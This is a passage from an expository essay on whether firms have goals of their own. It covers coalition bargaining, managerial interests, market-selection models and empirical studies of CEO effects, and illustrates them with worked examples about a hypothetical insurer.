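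Cyert and March thought that the parties bargain, largely through side payments. A side payment is whatever one party gives another for joining a coalition, and inside a firm it's often a promise about policy rather than money. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to build up strategy and neglect finance. The promise helps to determine what the school will become, rather than dividing a fixed pot of money among the dean's supporters. Cyert and March thought that most of what we call an organisation's goals comes from such commitments. The commitments may conflict, since the dean may have promised the accountants something incompatible the year before.

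A coalition of this kind aims for results that its members regard as good enough, rather than the maximum. Each goal, such as sales, market share or profit, has its own threshold, called an aspiration level. The level changes with experience, so a department that has easily met its target for three years will probably face a higher one. Managers look for a remedy when results fall short and otherwise leave things alone.

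They also attend to conflicting goals one at a time. Suppose the insurer wants to pay claims quickly and keep its costs down. In April complaints pile up, so the managers hire forty clerks. In October profit is below target, so they freeze hiring, and by the following April the complaints are back. Nobody ever decides how much money speed is worth. Whether an observer thought the insurer cared about its policyholders or about profit would depend on when they visited.

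Slack makes this workable, because spare money lets the insurer put off choosing between competing demands. When the money runs out, the people with the least bargaining power are likely to lose first. The chief executive's preferences then matter partly because he can disappoint some parties without serious consequences.

In a 1962 paper, March called the executive a "political broker". The executive has to find policies that enough people will accept, because he cannot settle the firm's conflicts by paying everyone off and getting them to agree on one overriding goal. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend far more time and energy managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. If they were right, replacing the chief executive leaves most of the bargaining parties in place, and the firm may change less than the new executive would like.

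Managers also use the information they report to bargain for resources. Suppose the head of claims needs 50 new clerks but asks for 60, and the finance director, expecting this, cuts every manager's request by a sixth. An honest manager who asks for 50 now gets about 42, so he learns to exaggerate too. Cyert and March recognised both the slanted reports and the adjustments readers make for them. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) call the resulting waste "influence costs". These include the time people spend lobbying, the bad decisions that follow when lobbying works, and the cost of the organisation's efforts to prevent it.

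Elaborate procedures are not, by themselves, evidence that the managerial bureaucracy has taken over a firm. Gibbons describes a model by Powell (2015) in which rules that restrict the flow of information, or the freedom to act on it, are a sensible defence against lobbying. For example, a firm may ignore all requests for staff between January and November simply because its directors are tired of being lobbied by department heads.

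Coalition theory explains inconsistency better than it predicts which goals a particular firm will pursue. Prediction would require knowing who has promised what to whom. Kotlar and colleagues cite a 2007 assessment that research on how organisations form their goals was much less refined than research on firms as wholes.

### Loyalty and the technostructure

Herbert Simon, who wrote *Organizations* with March, thought that people bargain less than this suggests. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he described identification, in which someone judges options by their consequences for a group rather than for himself. A loyal claims manager asks what would be good for the insurer and may never ask what would be good for himself. Identification gives another answer to the puzzle of why Joe earned money for Apple when he would rather have given it to Amnesty. He may simply think as an Apple employee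 while he is at work.

Identification could make a large staff act together without much supervision, but it doesn't guarantee that they serve the whole firm. A manager who has spent twenty years in claims may identify with the claims department and fight the rest of the company on its behalf, with no selfish motive. Gibbons contrasts Simon, who asked why organisations are more rational than their members, with March, who asked why they are less so. He thinks the same organisation can be both more and less rational than its members, though he finds March's question more useful.

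Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) makes the best-known claim that managers as a group have their own goals. Galbraith called the group that runs a large corporation the "technostructure" and thought the firm's goals were this group's goals. Its members want above all to make their own decisions. Losses or low earnings lead outsiders to interfere, while earnings above a certain level add little to the managers' independence. Chirat explains that Galbraith therefore expected managers to secure a comfortable profit first and then to make sales grow as fast as possible.

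This gives them a different attitude to risk from their shareholders'. Suppose the insurer can choose between a safe plan that earns 10 and a risky one with an even chance of earning 40 or losing 10. The risky plan earns 15 on average, and a shareholder who owns a little of a hundred companies would probably want it. Galbraith's managers would take the safe plan, because each has only one job. If the risky plan fails, bankers and angry directors step in and ask questions, and if it succeeds, most of the extra money goes to the shareholders.

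In a 1973 letter to the economist Paul Sweezy, Galbraith explained that he gave growth the leading role because it brings the corporate bureaucracy better salaries, more perks and easier promotion. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating the technostructure as an agent. If each manager gains from growth, each has a private reason to favour it, and the group needs no goal beyond those its members already share.

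### When managers act as one

Managers are most likely to agree when someone from outside threatens all of them. Suppose a rival offers to buy the insurer and plans to close its head office. The heads of claims, sales and underwriting would all lose their jobs, so they all have a reason to tell the board that the price is too low. They also all want a larger total budget. Once the total is settled, they compete for shares of it, because every clerk who goes to claims is one that underwriting cannot have. Growth may appeal to managers partly because it lets every department have more without taking it from another.

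Managers who share an interest may still not act on it. Suppose ten department heads could each help to defeat the takeover. A manager who helps gives up time and effort worth 10 to him, and improves the prospects of each of the ten by 3. The group gains 30, but the helper gets only 3 of that, so a selfish manager leaves the work to his colleagues. The managers will cooperate if they identify strongly enough with one another, or if somebody who controls promotions remembers who helped.

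*Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (Fama, 1980) gives reasons to expect disunity among managers. In Fama's view, managers rent out their talents, and their future salaries depend on how well their present firm appears to do. Junior managers can gain by stepping over lazy or incompetent superiors, so managers monitor their superiors as well as their subordinates. The executives just below the top all want the top job, which makes them well-informed critics of whoever has it. If the firm fails to reward good work, its best managers leave first. Fama expects little of this discipline to come from shareholders, who spread their money over many firms and so have little reason to watch any one closely. He denies that a corporation has owners in any meaningful sense, since shareholders own its capital and not the firm itself.

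Fama shows formally how a manager might pay for all his perks through lower later salaries. Each year employers revise their estimate of what a manager is worth based on his latest results. Suppose they give half the weight to last year's results, a quarter to those of the year before, and so on, halving the weight each time. A manager whose idleness costs his firm 100 this year then earns 50 less next year, 25 less the year after, and so on. If we ignore interest, his lost pay adds up to 100, so he gains nothing by hiding his idleness from the shareholders.

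That result holds only if employers use the evidence sensibly and the manager has enough of his career left. A manager who will retire in two years loses only 75 of the 100. Employers also change their estimates more slowly when luck plays a large part in a manager's results. Suppose they give last year only a tenth of the weight, and each earlier year nine-tenths as much as the year after it. A manager with five years left then loses about 41 of the 100. Fama acknowledges the problem of managers near retirement, but adds that a young manager may lose more than 100, because a bad early reputation can follow him for decades.

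Competition for jobs serves shareholders only if employers reward what shareholders want. If employers pay executives more for having run something large, as Baumol supposed, ambitious executives will each try to enlarge their own division. The firm will then grow beyond its most profitable size, even though its managers are competing with one another rather than acting as a group.

Fama also recognised that top managers who control the board might prefer colluding against shareholders to competing. He thought that outside directors could act as referees, with the threat of a takeover as a last resort. The directors' independence presumably depends a good deal on who picked them, and in the companies that Means described, management usually picked them.

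Managers can build empires without acting as a group. If every department head asks for more staff and the chief executive grants most of the requests, the insurer's workforce grows even though nobody has acted on behalf of the bureaucracy. Sacrifice would be better evidence of a coherent group. Suppose the insurer's managers could put off a hostile bidder by making the company look leaner, and the head of claims gave up ten of his own clerks to help. If department heads regularly made such sacrifices for one another and could count on their colleagues to do the same, it would be reasonable to say that the managers had a goal as a group. If each of them defended his own clerks and hoped that someone else would make the cuts, they would share an interest in surviving but could not act on it together.

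## Models in which competition selects what firms do

A department head who asks for more clerks has a goal, even if nobody wanted the whole insurer to grow. Models of market selection assume less about managers' goals. In the simplest models, managers may want anything or choose at random, and the economist asks only which firms will remain after some years of competition.

### Survival without foresight

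*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) starts from the difficulty of maximising profit when nobody knows the future. Suppose the insurer can expand into flood cover, which might make or lose a lot of money, or into pet insurance, which will probably earn a little. Its managers may prefer one gamble to the other, but they can't follow an instruction to pick whichever will earn the most, because nobody can know that beforehand.

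Alchian therefore looked at results instead of motives. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, and it gets that profit by doing better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be without knowing how anyone chose. An onlooker might mistake the luck of the drivers who are still moving for foresight. If the petrol stations move to another road, the drivers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

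Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. The firms that happened to use more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. The average firm therefore comes to use fewer workers, as it would if managers had calculated how to respond to the higher wages.

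A firm's long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old insurer may likewise have survived by luck, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many insurers started out.

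Alchian thought that businessmen, rather than acting at random, copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a conventional markup, and sometimes hit on something better by copying badly. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best possible method. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to climb down before it could reach the top of the heap.

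### Friedman's stronger claim

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman used selection to defend the standard assumption that firms maximise expected returns. He argued that firms whose behaviour happens to fit this assumption will prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns. The assumption would then predict well whether managers calculate, follow a habit or guess.

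This goes further than Alchian did, since being better than one's rivals is not the same as being as good as possible. Stephen Enke tried to close the gap in 1951. As Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, recount, he argued that where firms compete hard enough, only those at or near the best possible position earn enough to stay in business. *One analogy can hide another*, a 2009 history of Alchian's article, notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim it as their own. <br>

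The economist Tjalling Koopmans was not satisfied with Friedman's defence. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should assume selection and work out what follows from it. Profit maximisation might follow only in certain circumstances.

### What selection needs

Edith Penrose criticized the comparison with biology in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals must struggle to survive because they have more offspring than their food supply can support. Firms don't reproduce, and new competitors appear mostly because somebody expects to make money, so a theory that leaves out the profit motive has trouble explaining why competition is fierce enough to determine which firms survive. Her objection is a good one, but it requires only that the entrants want profit. The firms already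 in the market could still be there by luck.

Sidney Winter, in work that began in 1964, asked what makes a firm's success last from one year to the next. If insurers with half of the market price their policies well and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the rest don't grow, the share held by the first group depends on whether insurers keep their methods. If they all do, those that price well have about 72 per cent of the business after ten years and 87 per cent after twenty. But if each insurer chooses its method by coin toss every year, those that priced well last year are no more likely than the others to do so this year, and about half of the business will be badly priced however long the competition lasts. Other firms also can't easily learn from a success that nobody understands, because they don't know which part to copy.

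Selection also takes time. If insurers that price well grow only 1 per cent faster than the others, they take about seventy years to reach two thirds of the market, and by then the law, the risks and the customers will have changed. Competition is often weak enough for the difference to be that small. Selection can also act only on methods that somebody has tried, so it cannot favour the most profitable price if no insurer has found it.

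Daniel Levinthal's *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* adds that markets select firms and projects by how they perform now, which may be a poor guide to how they will perform later. He describes a model by Levinthal and Posen (2007) in which some firms perfect one part of the business first, such as the technology, while others work on technology, manufacturing and marketing together. The first group improves quickly and is more likely to survive early screening. Yet among the survivors, the second group does better on average, because its early results better predict how the whole business will eventually perform. Selection can therefore remove firms that would have done well if they had survived.

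### Routines and the firms that carry them

Richard Nelson and Winter offered an answer to the question of persistence in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where they argued that firms run largely on routines, regular ways of doing things such as setting premiums, hiring clerks or ordering supplies. As in Cyert and March's theory, a firm looks for a new routine mainly when results disappoint. A routine can also work as a truce. Once the claims and finance departments have settled who approves new posts, neither wants to reopen the argument, so the rule may last long after the reasons for it have gone.

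Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, which leaves open what corresponds to the animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives the example of a herd in which faster deer escape their predators and leave more offspring, which also tend to be fast. The offspring inherit genes, but it is the whole deer that escapes or is caught. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) make the same distinction in economics in *The Firm as an Interactor*. They call habits and routines "replicators", which people copy, and firms "interactors", which meet the environment as wholes and whose success or failure there determines which replicators last.

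Hodgson and Knudsen define a habit as an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way, which may lie unused for years. A new claims clerk can't copy a colleague's disposition directly. She watches what he does, does the same and eventually has a similar habit, though nothing in her brain need resemble his. She may therefore pick up quirks that have nothing to do with the original habit, or improve on it without noticing. (Automated firms might pass on their routines more exactly, since software can be duplicated.)

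A routine's success therefore depends on the firm's other routines. An insurer with an excellent pricing formula may also hire too many clerks. If the formula makes the insurer grow, the over-hiring grows too, and rivals who don't know why it succeeded may copy both. So a practice can be common among successful firms without having helped any of them.

### Whether selection favours profit

Even if routines persist, firms differ and competition lasts long enough, the survivors may not be the firms that try hardest to make a profit. One reason, which Mark Schaffer gave in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989), is that a firm can sometimes get ahead by lowering its own profit a little if this lowers its rival's profit more.

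Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 20 to make. If each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit given what the other makes, both make 26.67 units. Economists call this the Cournot outcome.

| Firm A makes | Firm B makes | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.67 | 26.67 | 46.67 | 711 | 711 |
| 40 | 26.67 | 33.33 | 533 | 356 |
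| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 800 | 400 |

If A makes 40 units instead, its profit falls from 711 to 533. But the lower price halves B's profit, so A now earns 178 more than B. If firms fund their growth from their own profits, A will outgrow B. An owner who closed the worse-performing firm each year would close B, even though only B still follows the Cournot rule.

If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, the difference between their profits is (80*a* − *a*²) − (80*b* − *b*²). A controls only the first bracket, which is largest when *a* is 40, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so if both firms maximise their lead, each makes 40 units, the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. Selection for relative success can therefore eliminate the whole industry's profits, which benefits its customers.

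B might instead react as a profit maximiser and cut its output to 20, the best reply to a rival that will certainly make 40. A then earns 800, more than before. This gives A's owners a reason to hire one of Baumol's sales-minded managers, provided that B knows about him and believes he will keep output at 40.

Schaffer's argument requires firms large enough to affect the price. One farm among thousands can't hurt the others by growing more wheat, so the output that earns it the most profit also gives it the largest advantage over them. The argument is also weaker if a firm survives by earning some fixed amount, whatever its rivals earn. An insurer that must earn 600 to pay its lenders would be safe with 711 and in trouble with 533, even if 533 was far more than its competitor earned.

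A second reason concerns luck rather than rivalry. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) model a firm whose earnings are positive on average but uncertain. The entrepreneur decides how much cash to pay out and how much to keep, and the firm fails if its cash runs out. They measure profit by the payments that investors and the entrepreneur can expect to receive from the firm. Later payments count for less than earlier ones, and cash that is never paid out is of no use to the owners.

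A firm's cash protects it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the last. Above some level, the profit maximiser therefore does better to pay out any further cash. Its reserve never grows past that level, so a long enough run of losses eventually uses it up. Suppose the chance of failure is one in a thousand each time the firm falls below its maximum reserve and has to rebuild. The firm then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand such episodes, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Dutta and Radner prove that the profit maximiser is certain to fail eventually and that its expected lifetime is finite.

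Other firms may last for ever. Suppose a firm pays out a steady amount *w* each year, which is less than its average earnings *m*. In a simple case of the model, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*),

where *y* is its starting cash and *s* is the yearly variance of its earnings, a measure of how much they swing. With average earnings of 10, payments of 8, starting cash of 100 and a variance of 400, the chance is about 63 per cent. With twice the starting cash it is 86 per cent. Such a firm keeps more money than its owners would like, which is just what shareholders complain of in cautious managers.

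Dutta and Radner show that investors may fund firms that do not maximise profit if firms differ enough in productivity. An unusually productive firm can pay investors the going rate of return and have profit left over, which its entrepreneur can use to build a larger reserve. If new firms' behaviour varies enough, almost none of the firms that survive after a long time will have been maximising profit.

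The result also assumes that the firm has no riskless way to earn money, that the returns on extra capital eventually diminish, and that the firm cannot raise new money when its cash runs out, though a real insurer with good prospects often could. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers might change their results. A finite lifetime can also be long. If profit maximisers typically lasted three hundred years, the theorem would matter little to anyone studying an industry over thirty years.

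The owners also have no reason to regret the failure, since they have taken the money out and can invest it elsewhere. They may do better with a firm that pays them well and eventually fails than with one that pays little and lasts for ever. Selection in this model favours firms that behave as if survival were their goal, which may not be what their owners want.

In some models, profit maximisers come to dominate the market. According to Blume and Easley, Nelson and Winter showed this in a model with fixed prices and the same technology for all firms, where profit maximisers' retained earnings grow fastest. In earlier work, Blume and Easley let prices change as firms grow, and found that inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones. For example, one way of making cable may be cheapest while copper is cheap. As the firms that use it expand, their demand raises the price of copper, and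 another method becomes the most profitable. The market may never settle, and a firm that would have been the best later can disappear during a bad spell.

So Friedman's defence works best in markets where many small firms keep the same methods, prices are steady and money is easy to raise. It works worst in markets with a few large firms, whose goals people argue about most.

### What the market selects

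Some philosophers and economists have suggested that if the market selects a firm as a coherent unit, the firm must be a genuine agent. In *Firms, agency, and evolution*, Schulz (2016) tests this argument with a computer model of a competitive market. Each firm in the model consists of offices, and how well an office does depends on how many of its workers exceed expectations.

Selection can involve groups in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, offices with many hard workers expand, so hard workers become more common in the industry. We could describe this as selection among workers, with good colleagues as part of a worker's circumstances. In the second, a successful office also founds new offices that resemble it. The office then has something like offspring, and we can measure its success by counting offices rather than workers.

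Schulz finds that the market selects offices and firms as collective units in some cases but not in others. In his model, selection acts first on offices, and firms rise or fall as a by-product. An insurer with a superb flood office and a mediocre life office may grow because of the flood office alone. It would then be odd to infer that the insurer as a whole is the agent the market selected.

Even where selection acts on whole units, it is doubtful that we can infer they are agents. Oak trees succeed or fail as wholes, but nobody infers from this that they can weigh up alternatives. A firm's selection as a unit is evidence that its parts work together, but not that it forms judgements and acts on them, which List requires of an agent.

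### Selection between firms and inside them

Levinthal points out in *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* that a firm's profits reach its employees only through its accounts and its system of rewards. So while the market selects among firms, each firm also selects among its employees, and it may favour different people from the ones who make it profitable. Robert Jackall, for example, describes American corporations in which promotion depended a great deal on pleasing one's superiors.

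Suppose two firms have 100 managers each. Empire builders, who enlarge their departments whether or not doing so raises profits, make up 20 per cent of managers in the lean firm and 60 per cent in the bloated one, an average of 40 per cent. The lean firm is more profitable, so it grows to 120 managers while the other shrinks to 80. If the percentage within each firm stays the same, the average falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60, or 36 per cent.

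But empire builders also have more subordinates to recommend them and more achievements to report. Suppose they win enough promotions to raise their share by 10 percentage points in each firm, to 30 and 70 per cent. Their average share is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70, or 46 per cent. Empire builders have become more common even though competition between the firms worked against them.

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects:

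Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is the share of empire builders in a firm, and *w* is the firm's size afterwards divided by its size before. A bar and E both mean an average over the firms, and Δ means "change in". The first term measures selection between firms and is negative when firms with more empire builders grow less. The second measures change inside firms, with more weight on those that grew.

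In the example, *w* is 1.2 for the lean firm and 0.8 for the bloated one, so its average is 1. The first term is the average of 0.2 × (−20) and −0.2 × 20, which is −4. The second is the average of 1.2 × 10 and 0.8 × 10, which is 10. Together they raise the share by 6 points, from 40 to 46. If promotion had added less than 4 points in each firm, the share would have fallen.

The equation is true of any such set of numbers, so it can't show why the lean firm grew. The firm might have been lucky with the weather. The equation does show that selection between firms depends on differences between them. If both had started with 40 per cent, one could have driven the other out of business without changing the average.

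Competition can also run out of differences between firms to select on. Suppose the same growth rates and promotions continue for four rounds. The lean firm then has about five sixths of all the managers, but it has come to resemble the firm it beat, with empire builders making up 60 per cent of its managers. The average across both firms is 67 per cent. Further competition can't bring that average below 60 per cent unless new lean firms enter or the lean firm changes how it promotes people.

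Firms can reduce the conflict between the two levels by rewarding managers for profit instead of headcount. *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm* emphasises another remedy, the shared norms and moral feelings that lead people to cooperate even when they would gain by cheating. A firm whose managers would be ashamed to hire unnecessary staff may need fewer rules against it. It is hard to know from a model how much real firms depend on shame.

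### When a goal only describes the survivors

Suppose again that most surviving insurers have large claims departments, which once helped them to pay quickly. Then customers start filing claims online, and the speed of payment no longer depends on the number of clerks. At one insurer, the managers notice that the clerks are idle and cut the department. They wanted fast payment or profit, and the clerks were a means to it. Another insurer follows its old formula and keeps hiring a clerk for every thousand policies until it fails.

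If most insurers are like the second, "insurers want large claims departments" only described which practices had survived, though it could have predicted the industry well for twenty years. No one at the second insurer had a goal that the large department served, and nothing there would have corrected the practice when it stopped working, just as one of Alchian's drivers stays on the same road after the petrol has gone.

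In an intermediate case, the hiring formula adds clerks when payments are late and removes them when payments are early, but the person who wrote it has retired and nobody now thinks about speed. The insurer would still adjust to the online claims by itself. Fast payment therefore seems to be its operative goal, even though competition may explain why insurers with that formula have survived.

The Price equation helps to distinguish these cases across an industry. If the average claims department shrinks mainly because insurers with large departments lose business, the change appears in the first term and is due to selection. If the same insurers cut their own departments, the change appears in the second term. A change in the second term doesn't prove that anyone pursued profit, since the insurers may have copied a successful rival without knowing why it had fewer clerks. To find out, one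 would have to look at what their managers did when the copied practice began to lose money.

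## Statistical studies of whether executives change what firms do

Statisticians can rarely ask managers why they did something, but they have data on profits, debts, dividends and when chief executives started and left. They can use these data to run rough versions of the replacement test, by comparing firms before and after a change of chief executive, and of the pressure test, by comparing firms that face different levels of competition or takeover risk.

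These studies mostly measure a firm's performance rather than its goals. A new chief executive at an insurer might raise profit by a fifth by catching more fraudulent claims, without changing the insurer's goals. If she also pays off its debts and sells its travel business, she has changed its policies, but possibly still for the sake of profit. There is evidence of a new goal only if the insurer starts or stops giving up profit for something else.

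### How much profit depends on the chief executive

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began a long line of research in 1972 with a study of large corporations. Researchers in this tradition usually take the return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what a firm owns, for many firms over many years. They work out how much of the variation goes with the calendar year, since most firms do badly in a recession, then how much goes with the industry, and then how much with the firm itself. The share of the variation that then coincides with the tenures of different chief executives is called the "CEO effect". *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) cites a typical result from 2007, in which years accounted for 3.6 per cent of the variation, industries for 11.8, firms for 19.1 and chief executives for 13.4. About half remained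 unexplained.

People have read such percentages in opposite ways, because 13 per cent is less than the firm's own share but a lot for one person. Lieberson and O'Connor's study became the standard evidence that leaders matter little, but Thomas (1988) argued that it and later studies like it had shown all along that individual leaders make a difference.

The measured effect of chief executives may also be partly luck. If a coin toss decided whether the insurer earned 4 or 6 per cent each year, one chief executive might get 6, 6, 4 and 6 over four years, and the next might get 4, 4, 6 and 4. Their averages would be 5.5 and 4.5, so the method would attribute a quarter of the variation to them. Over many such sequences it would attribute a seventh to them on average, even though neither had any effect on earnings.

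In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza measured this problem with data on about 1,400 American firms from 1993 to 2012. He replaced their real profits with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and ran the usual analysis again. Quigley and Graffin later repeated the exercise and added multilevel modelling, which accounts for chief executives being grouped within firms and firms within industries.

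| Analysis | CEO effect with real profits | CEO effect with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, usual method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza subtracted the random figure from the real one and concluded that only 4 or 5 per cent of the variation was clearly due to chief executives. That subtracts too much, because real profits are not purely random, so chance adds less to the real figure than to the random one. When Quigley and Graffin applied a standard correction for the number of executives in the analysis, the random figure fell from 11 per cent to zero, but the real one fell only from 18 to 13.

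The luck in Fitza's simulation changed every year, but real luck can last longer than a year. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors, and other executives get to launch products that their predecessors developed. Quigley and Graffin acknowledge that they have not dealt with this kind of luck, but they think it will most likely cancel out over many chief executives, since it hides some real differences and creates some false ones.

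Luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure wouldn't cancel out. Suppose good chief executives add 2 points to profit, bad ones subtract 2, and this luck adds or subtracts another 2. Half of them will then seem to make no difference, and the other half will seem to raise or lower profit by 4 points. The variance, which is the average of the squared effects, rises from 4 to 8, so half of the measured CEO effect is luck. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method is used. The true figure could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about a fifth.

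The results of the usual analysis also depend on the order in which researchers enter the variables. When Quigley and Graffin entered chief executives before everything else, the share of variation in profits attributed to chief executives rose from 18 to 53 per cent. Much of what is distinctive about a firm's profits coincides with who was running it, so the researcher has to decide whether to attribute it to the firm or to the chief executive.

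Even a perfect estimate of the CEO effect would measure how much chief executives differ, not how much power they have. If every candidate to run the insurer wanted size above all and was equally good at achieving it, replacing one with another would change nothing. The CEO effect would be zero, even though each one set the insurer's goal while in office.

### Executives who move from one firm to another

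In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) studied firms' policies as well as their performance. They followed top managers who moved from one firm to another and checked whether the same policies appeared at both. If debt falls at an insurer when a finance director arrives, and falls again at a retailer when she moves there, the policy seems to be hers. They found such patterns in investment, finance and organisation, and called them differences in "style".

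This is weaker evidence for the influence of key people than it would be if boards assigned executives to firms at random. A retailer that has already decided to pay off its debts, for example, will look for a finance director known for paying off debts. The retailer's earlier decision then explains both her arrival and the new policy, and it might have done much the same with someone else.

The statistics have also held up badly. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the study and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked. These fictitious careers produced patterns of style about as strong as the real ones, so much of the original result may come from the method. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) had a larger sample and also failed to reproduce the original result.

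Even if managers have different styles, they may share the same goals. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, use a model to show how small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions when a firm's environment is complex. Managers cannot attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they know. A chief executive who trained as an actuary might spend her first year on pricing, while one who came from advertising might spend it on the brand, though both want to increase profit.

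### Successions that nobody chose

Boards often dismiss a chief executive after a run of bad years. If an insurer's losses came from storms, profit will probably recover under any successor, and someone who simply compares profit before and after the change will credit the successor. Boards also change chief executives when they want to change direction. An insurer that shrinks under a new chief executive may be doing what its board had already decided.

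Koren, Orbán and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and firm performance*, address part of this problem with records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022. They compare real changes of chief executive with fake ones, assigned at random to firms whose leadership had not changed. Results may also fluctuate around the fake changes, and the size of those fluctuations shows how much of the apparent effect of real changes is noise. Koren and colleagues estimate that a better chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3 per cent and a worse one lowers it by 2 per cent. These effects are modest compared with the fame of some executives, though most Hungarian firms are small. Because no board decided on the fake changes, the comparison can't entirely rule out that owners made other changes at the same time as the real ones.

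*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used hospital records for the chief executives of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. Illness is hard to schedule, and a firm keeps the same chief executive before, during and after a hospital stay, so the comparison doesn't depend on whom the board would have picked. Profitability and investment fell when chief executives were in hospital, especially at growing and family-controlled firms and when the chief executive was young. The absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. An earlier paper of the same name (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2010) found that performance also declined after a chief executive's death or a death in their family, but not after the death of a board member.

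These studies show that somebody has to do the chief executive's job, but not that another person would do it differently. If nobody at the insurer can sign a large contract while its chief executive is in hospital, profit may fall even if every possible replacement would have signed the same contract. Cases in which the chief executive never comes back are more useful for the replacement test.

In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) identified 449 chief executives of listed American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They focused on the 152 sudden deaths, such as those from car crashes or from heart attacks without earlier signs of illness, because a long illness gives the board time to prepare and may itself damage the firm. They excluded ten suicides because poor business results might have contributed to them.

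On average, the share price fell by about 1 per cent relative to the market over the four days around the announcement, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of cases the shares fell by at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11 per cent, about twice as much as in an ordinary period of the same length. Shareholders lost 3.4 per cent on average when a chief executive under 59 died, and gained 4.4 per cent when one over 65 died. Among founders, the average loss was 5.9 per cent for the young and the average gain was 7 per cent for the old.

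To test whether investors had judged these chief executives' worth correctly, Jenter and colleagues compared the firms' later performance with that of similar firms whose chief executives had lived. Average profitability hardly changed, as Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had found in a smaller sample. But individual firms' profitability rose or fell unusually far, and the share price reaction had predicted the direction. Among the third of firms with the worst price reactions, failures over the next three years were 8.5 percentage points more common than among similar firms, while among the third with the best reactions they were 5.7 points less common.

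The gains are hard to reconcile with the view that a firm simply pursues its owners' goals. If shareholders had the chief executive who served them best, net of pay, losing that person could not make their shares more valuable. Jenter and colleagues conclude that the firms were badly matched with their chief executives or overpaid them. They suspect poor matches more than overpayment, because pay was small relative to the value of most firms, but they could compare the predecessor's salary with the successor's in only 48 cases.

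A chief executive may be a bad match for a firm for reasons unrelated to goals. Shareholders might welcome the departure of either an energetic empire builder or a 70-year-old who wanted profit but no longer understood the market. Changes in policy are slightly better evidence about goals. After sudden deaths, sales growth, dividends and cash holdings changed by unusually large amounts, so at least some successors ran their firms differently. On average the firms held less cash, as one would expect if the old chief executives had hoarded it. But they also cut their dividends, so the money does not seem to have gone to shareholders as dividends.

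Boards chose the successors, even though nobody chose the deaths, so a firm that changes course after its founder dies may be following the new chief executive or doing what its owners had wanted for years. The firms in the sample were also mostly small, with median assets of 92 million dollars, and founders ran 40 per cent of them. The results may therefore not apply to a corporation with a hundred thousand employees.

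### When managers no longer fear a takeover

A change in takeover law can reduce the pressure on managers without replacing them. In the 1980s, American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) therefore compares factories in the same state, only some of which belonged to newly protected companies. A local recession would hit both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

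Wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell.

This is better evidence about goals than the studies of chief executives, because the law did not make managers less able. If they ran the same plants less profitably after their state passed it, they were probably now free to do something they had already wanted to do, or to stop doing something they disliked. The fear of losing their jobs had made them serve shareholders better than they would have chosen to.

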